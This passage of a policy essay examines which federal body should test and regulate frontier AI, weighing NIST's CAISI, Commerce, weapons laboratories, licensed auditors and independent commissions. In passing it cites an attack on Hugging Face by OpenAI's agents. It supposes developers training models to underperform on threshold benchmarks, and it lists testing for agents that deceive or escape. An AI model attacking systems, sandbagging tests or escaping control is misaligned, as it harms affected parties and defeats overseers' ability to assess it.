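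Aviation had this problem in the 1970s, when pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration because it could suspend their licenses. Since 1976, NASA has collected the reports instead and removed the names before sharing them, while the FAA has kept its powers. A similar division for AI would leave CAISI to receive companies' confidential information and give another agency the power to penalize them.

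### What binding standards would do to NIST

Two days after Senator Cantwell published her plan for binding standards, Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, favored NIST's voluntary, flexible standards over prescriptive mandates in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026). He does want a federal AI law that replaces the states' different rules with a single set. Michael Kratsios of the White House science office has a more commercial reason for keeping CAISI to standards work. He told a House hearing that good standards would help the technology spread across many industries, MeriTalk reported.

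Members of Congress who worry about AI safety also often assign the work to NIST. On October 22, George Whitesides, a co-chair of the new AI safety caucus, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*, the bill would have NIST work with companies to protect models from distillation attacks, in which an outsider extracts a model's valuable abilities. Any guidance NIST wrote would be voluntary.

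Binding standards could reduce companies' goodwill toward NIST even if another agency enforced them. An engineer who helps write a voluntary testing guide can admit that her company's model failed a test, because this helps everyone improve the guide. If the model must pass the guide's tests to go on sale, the company is likely to send a lawyer with her and argue for a test that its model passes. NIST would probably hear less about failures and more about wording. Companies would also have a reason to complain to the commerce secretary or Congress, which could put NIST's scientists under pressure they rarely face now.

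But a tester needs the public's trust as well as the companies'. In an August comment, the Cato Institute's Londoño dismissed the White House's voluntary testing framework because it was unpublished and by invitation only. He argued that an evaluation system should settle people's fears about whether models are safe. A secret system does little to help a hospital decide whether to use a model, even if the developer is comfortable with it. Defenders of voluntary testing therefore have to show that NIST would publish enough to reassure the public without losing the companies' consent. CAISI did this in 2024 with its reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

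NIST's history also suggests that it could compel companies to provide information without becoming a regulator. Under a 2002 law, it investigates building collapses and can enter the site and subpoena evidence. It cannot assign legal blame, and nobody can use its reports in a lawsuit for damages. NIST has used these powers to investigate the 2021 collapse of Champlain Towers South, a Florida apartment building. Congress could give CAISI similar authority to investigate serious AI incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The comparison is limited because CAISI would be subpoenaing the same few companies that lend it their models, whereas the owners of collapsed buildings are not NIST's regular research partners.

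Cantwell's framework goes further than this in both respects. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, developers would have to give qualified testers and auditors the access they need. The binding standards are the greater threat to NIST's position, because anyone who loses money over a pass mark will blame the agency that set it. Subpoenaing test records to establish what happened is closer to NIST's usual work.

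### A separate office that borrows NIST's science

The FRONTIER Act would give the licensing of auditors to a new under secretary rather than to NIST. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group in Washington, supports this arrangement but argues that Congress should also invest heavily in CAISI, which the bill does not mention, to make it much stronger. In his view, the center would supply testing methods that both government and industry respect, while other officials handled licensing and enforcement.

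The government already divides the work this way for voting machines. Under the Help America Vote Act of 2002, NIST examines private laboratories that want to test the machines and recommends the competent ones to the Election Assistance Commission, a separate agency that decides which to accredit. If a laboratory loses its accreditation, its dispute is with the commission, and NIST can keep advising both. CAISI could similarly examine the methods of applicants for AI auditor licenses and send the under secretary a recommendation. The July text would allow this but leaves it to the secretary, so CAISI's scientists might never see the applications.

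The separation would not be complete. King also suggests that a model should count as a frontier model if it scores high enough on benchmarks that Commerce designates, however much computing power its training used. This would avoid relying on a fixed computing threshold that goes out of date. But if CAISI supplied the benchmarks, its scores would determine which developers had legal duties. If the duties began at a score of 70 percent, a developer whose model scored 72 would have a reason to attack the test or train the model to do slightly worse on it. Secret questions and repeated tests would make this harder, but CAISI would still share some of the regulator's unpopularity.

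Asked why Congress should license private verifiers instead of paying CAISI to run the tests, Hadfield answers that "the tests don't exist yet." Researchers can find many faults in a powerful model but cannot say when they have looked hard enough to call it safe. She says a few small organizations, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, do the strongest independent work, and she expects licensing to bring them more investment and talent. She developed the idea with colleagues at Fathom, the group that promotes it, so she has a stake in it.

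Her answer explains why the government shouldn't rely on CAISI alone, but it also makes CAISI more necessary. Because the science is young, an official who licenses verifiers needs someone who can tell a good new test from a bad one. If the under secretary's office can't afford to hire such people and CAISI has no duty to help, the verifiers will largely judge themselves.

### Promoting American AI and policing it

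Commerce exists partly to help American companies sell their products. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the department to set up a program to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips to models. CAISI's duties include guarding American companies against burdensome foreign rules. A secretary who halted a leading model might therefore be withdrawing a product the department was promoting abroad and giving a Chinese competitor time to catch up.

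Some advocates of a bigger testing program seem untroubled by this. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a laboratory under Commerce that would identify and reduce AI security risks and encourage other countries to adopt American AI products. Both tasks need people who understand the technology. But if the laboratory found a serious flaw in a model, it would have to decide how openly to disclose it to the foreign customers it was trying to attract.

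Congress has previously separated the job of promoting a technology from the job of regulating its safety. The Atomic Energy Commission both encouraged nuclear power and regulated it, and by the early 1970s critics thought its promotional work was compromising its regulation. In 1974, Congress abolished the commission and gave the safety work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

Commerce's defenders can reply that the department already restricts sales on security grounds. The order against Anthropic is strong evidence that Commerce is not simply a captive of the AI industry. Lutnick blocked the newest models of one of the country's most valuable AI companies within days of their release, even though the company was preparing to go public.

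Commerce's record on chips is less reassuring. Lau and colleagues report that the administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for months. About a quarter of the chips that Commerce had approved for Chinese buyers by May were for Tencent and Alibaba, which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The New York Times also reported that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure.

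The two cases suggest that a general preference for industry is not the main danger. Commerce treated one American company severely and accommodated another, and the White House or people close to it were heavily involved in both cases. Moving the work to the Energy Department would not change that, since its secretary serves the same president. Industry is also divided. In November, the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for giving the government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

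A statute could still reduce the conflict within Commerce between promoting exports and assessing models. Congress could bar officials who assess models from working on export promotion and forbid the secretary to consider the effect on a company's sales. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this conflict, because it would not require the secretary to weigh a model's commercial benefits before halting it. But the bill allows and never requires the secretary to issue an order, so a secretary who put exports first could choose not to issue one.

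### Weapons tests, clearances and computing power

Security clearances matter most in tests for nuclear weapons risks, and most people with the right clearances work for or with the Energy Department. Gottheimer's complaint that private testers lack clearances and capacity also applies to much of CAISI, which has a small staff and little money for computing.

The need for secrets and special equipment varies a good deal from one kind of test to another.

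| Test | What testers need most | Who is best equipped |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Classified weapons designs | Energy Department's weapons laboratories |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Specialist scientists, secure laboratories and some classified research | Energy, Defense and Homeland Security laboratories |
| Cyberattacks | Realistic networks and knowledge of foreign hackers' methods | NSA for classified tests, CAISI for others |
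| Agents that deceive or escape | Close access to the model, long experiments and a lot of computing power | Developers, CAISI and private researchers |

The administration has already given some of the sensitive work to agencies other than NIST. President Trump's June order requires the NSA, the Defense Department, CISA, the national cyber director and the president's science adviser to create the classified cyber benchmarks, according to the Congressional Research Service. NIST is not among them, though it helps with the separate framework under which companies share their models. In July, the White House started Gold Eagle, an initiative to coordinate federal reports of software weaknesses. Commerce is a member, but the White House did not name CAISI among the participants, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

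NIST could still be the right place for the work, since an office can lead a testing program without owning every laboratory. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes keeping CAISI at NIST, enlarging it into "CAISI+" and having it coordinate the response to an AI crisis. The weapons laboratories could then run the nuclear tests and tell CAISI whether a model had passed, without revealing the questions. CAISI has worked with the Energy and Defense departments in roughly this way since 2024.

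The federation's other plan, the national laboratory under Commerce, would be a federally funded research and development center, which a university, nonprofit or company runs for the government under a long contract. This would ease the staff shortage, because contractors can hire faster than the government and pay more than the federal scale. The federation thinks no existing federal institution has the necessary flexibility, scale and technical depth. NIST already sponsors a center of this kind for cybersecurity, run by the nonprofit MITRE, so the arrangement would not be new to Commerce. However, Commerce would have to check the contractor's ties to AI companies, and Congress would have to fund the laboratory.

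The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* suggests dividing the work between departments. Research centers chosen by the Defense Department would assess the government's standards for evaluating frontier models. NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, would publish the criteria for becoming a "trusted partner," one of the organizations that get early access to a new model under the June order. The title has no established criteria at present, so nobody can properly judge whether a partner is qualified. This division seems sensible because Defense has the clearances to read the work it would check, and NIST's criteria would be public.

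Even people who dislike AI regulation tend to want more expertise in government. The Cato Institute praised a federal policy framework for urging Congress to make sure national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand frontier models. This is the easiest part of the program to agree on because the government can learn what a model can do without committing to any action.

Secret testing also has drawbacks. When the NSA reports that a model is dangerous, the developer may not see the evidence, and outside scientists cannot check it. Complaints like Anthropic's in June about "verbal evidence" would become routine. The Congressional Research Service also warns that storing sensitive details of many companies' models on federal computers would create an attractive target for hackers. NIST therefore has an advantage over an intelligence agency for tests that don't require secrecy,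 because it usually publishes its methods.

### Political use of the powers

In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), complained that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria." ARI wants the government to hold each developer's safety plan to published minimum standards. Besides the order against Anthropic, officials delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6, again with little involvement from CAISI, according to Transformer. Congress had passed no AI statute authorizing these delays, so the danger of arbitrary power is a poor argument for leaving things as they are.

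Anthropic had particular reason to be suspicious. In March, the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk after it insisted that the military not use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. No public evidence shows that the June order was a reprisal, but the letter gave no reasons that would rule it out. The dispute seems to have affected CAISI as well. Mitchell reported that when Commerce replaced Collin Burns as director, it said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. According to the Washington Post, as cited by MeriTalk, the White House removed Burns after realizing he had once worked for Anthropic. A developer's former employee does have a potential conflict of interest, but few people understand frontier models without having worked at one of these companies, and an office that rejected all such candidates would struggle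 to recruit.

A conflict of interest may also keep a secretary from acting. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions about Megaspeed, but they have not reported any findings. The same question could arise if a secretary whose relatives own shares in an AI developer had to decide whether to halt its model.

Several critics want more protection for career scientists. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026) that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make the policy. In February 2025, when the institute was facing cuts, Jim Secreto, a former Commerce official under Biden, told Axios that even a president who wanted a different policy would do best to keep the department's technical staff and add to it.

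The center has moved closer to the White House. According to The Information, cited in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, Lutnick invited Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage the center in the spring of 2026. By October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with Commerce. Commerce can evidently be the center's legal home while others direct much of its work, which limits what Congress can achieve by choosing a department.

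### Confirmation, courts and commissions

Requiring the Senate to confirm the head of an AI office would help a little, because senators could question the nominee in public and reject someone unqualified. But the Senate had confirmed Lutnick before he sent the June letter, and it has since confirmed Arvind Raman, the NIST director who also runs CAISI. Senators vote on a nominee only once, and their vote does not restrain what the person later does under pressure from the president.

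Courts can demand reasons for a particular decision, which is closer to what was missing in June. But the export control law shields Commerce's decisions from most of the review that courts normally give agencies. The FRONTIER Act would be an improvement, because a final order halting a model would need written findings that a judge could examine. It would offer less protection against a short block, because a provisional order can last 45 days before ordinary court review begins, longer than the 18 days that Anthropic's models were unavailable.

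The bill might not prevent a repeat of June either, because it limits other federal restrictions only if they are based on imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick's letter instead cited the danger that a foreign military could use the technology for intelligence, and a later secretary could send the same letter.

In her article on the June draft, Hadfield described an alternative in which a federal or state attorney general could ask a court to block a product that a verifier found too dangerous to release. The government would then have to persuade a judge before the company lost its sales, instead of defending an order afterward. In an emergency, judges can issue temporary orders within hours. Persuading a judge would be harder if the evidence was classified or the judge could not follow it, and CAISI's testers would be useful as expert witnesses.

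An independent commission would spread power among several members from both parties, with fixed terms and legal protection from dismissal. Members who disagreed with a decision could publish their reasons. The protection from dismissal has become less reliable. In 2025, Trump dismissed two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without alleging the misconduct that the law requires for removal, and the Supreme Court let one dismissal take effect while the case continued. The FTC's chairman now sits on the White House's Super Intelligence Force. A new commission would also have to recruit technical staff from the same small group of people that CAISI has trouble hiring.

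Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has called for an independent body led by industry, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organization that most American stockbrokers must join. It can fine or expel them, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees it and must approve most of its rules. An AI version would have industry money and expertise and could pay engineers well. Congress would still have to make membership compulsory and choose a department to supervise the body, and it might choose Commerce.

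The Cato Institute would rather avoid government licensing altogether. Its paper *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* approves of the accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September, which lets them choose their own auditors, but objects that the accord does not make clear when, how or on what grounds the government may intervene. ARI, which wants binding standards, made much the same complaint about the administration's delays. Congress could partly address this complaint by requiring any official who blocks a model, whether under export law or a new AI statute, to give the company written reasons within a few days.
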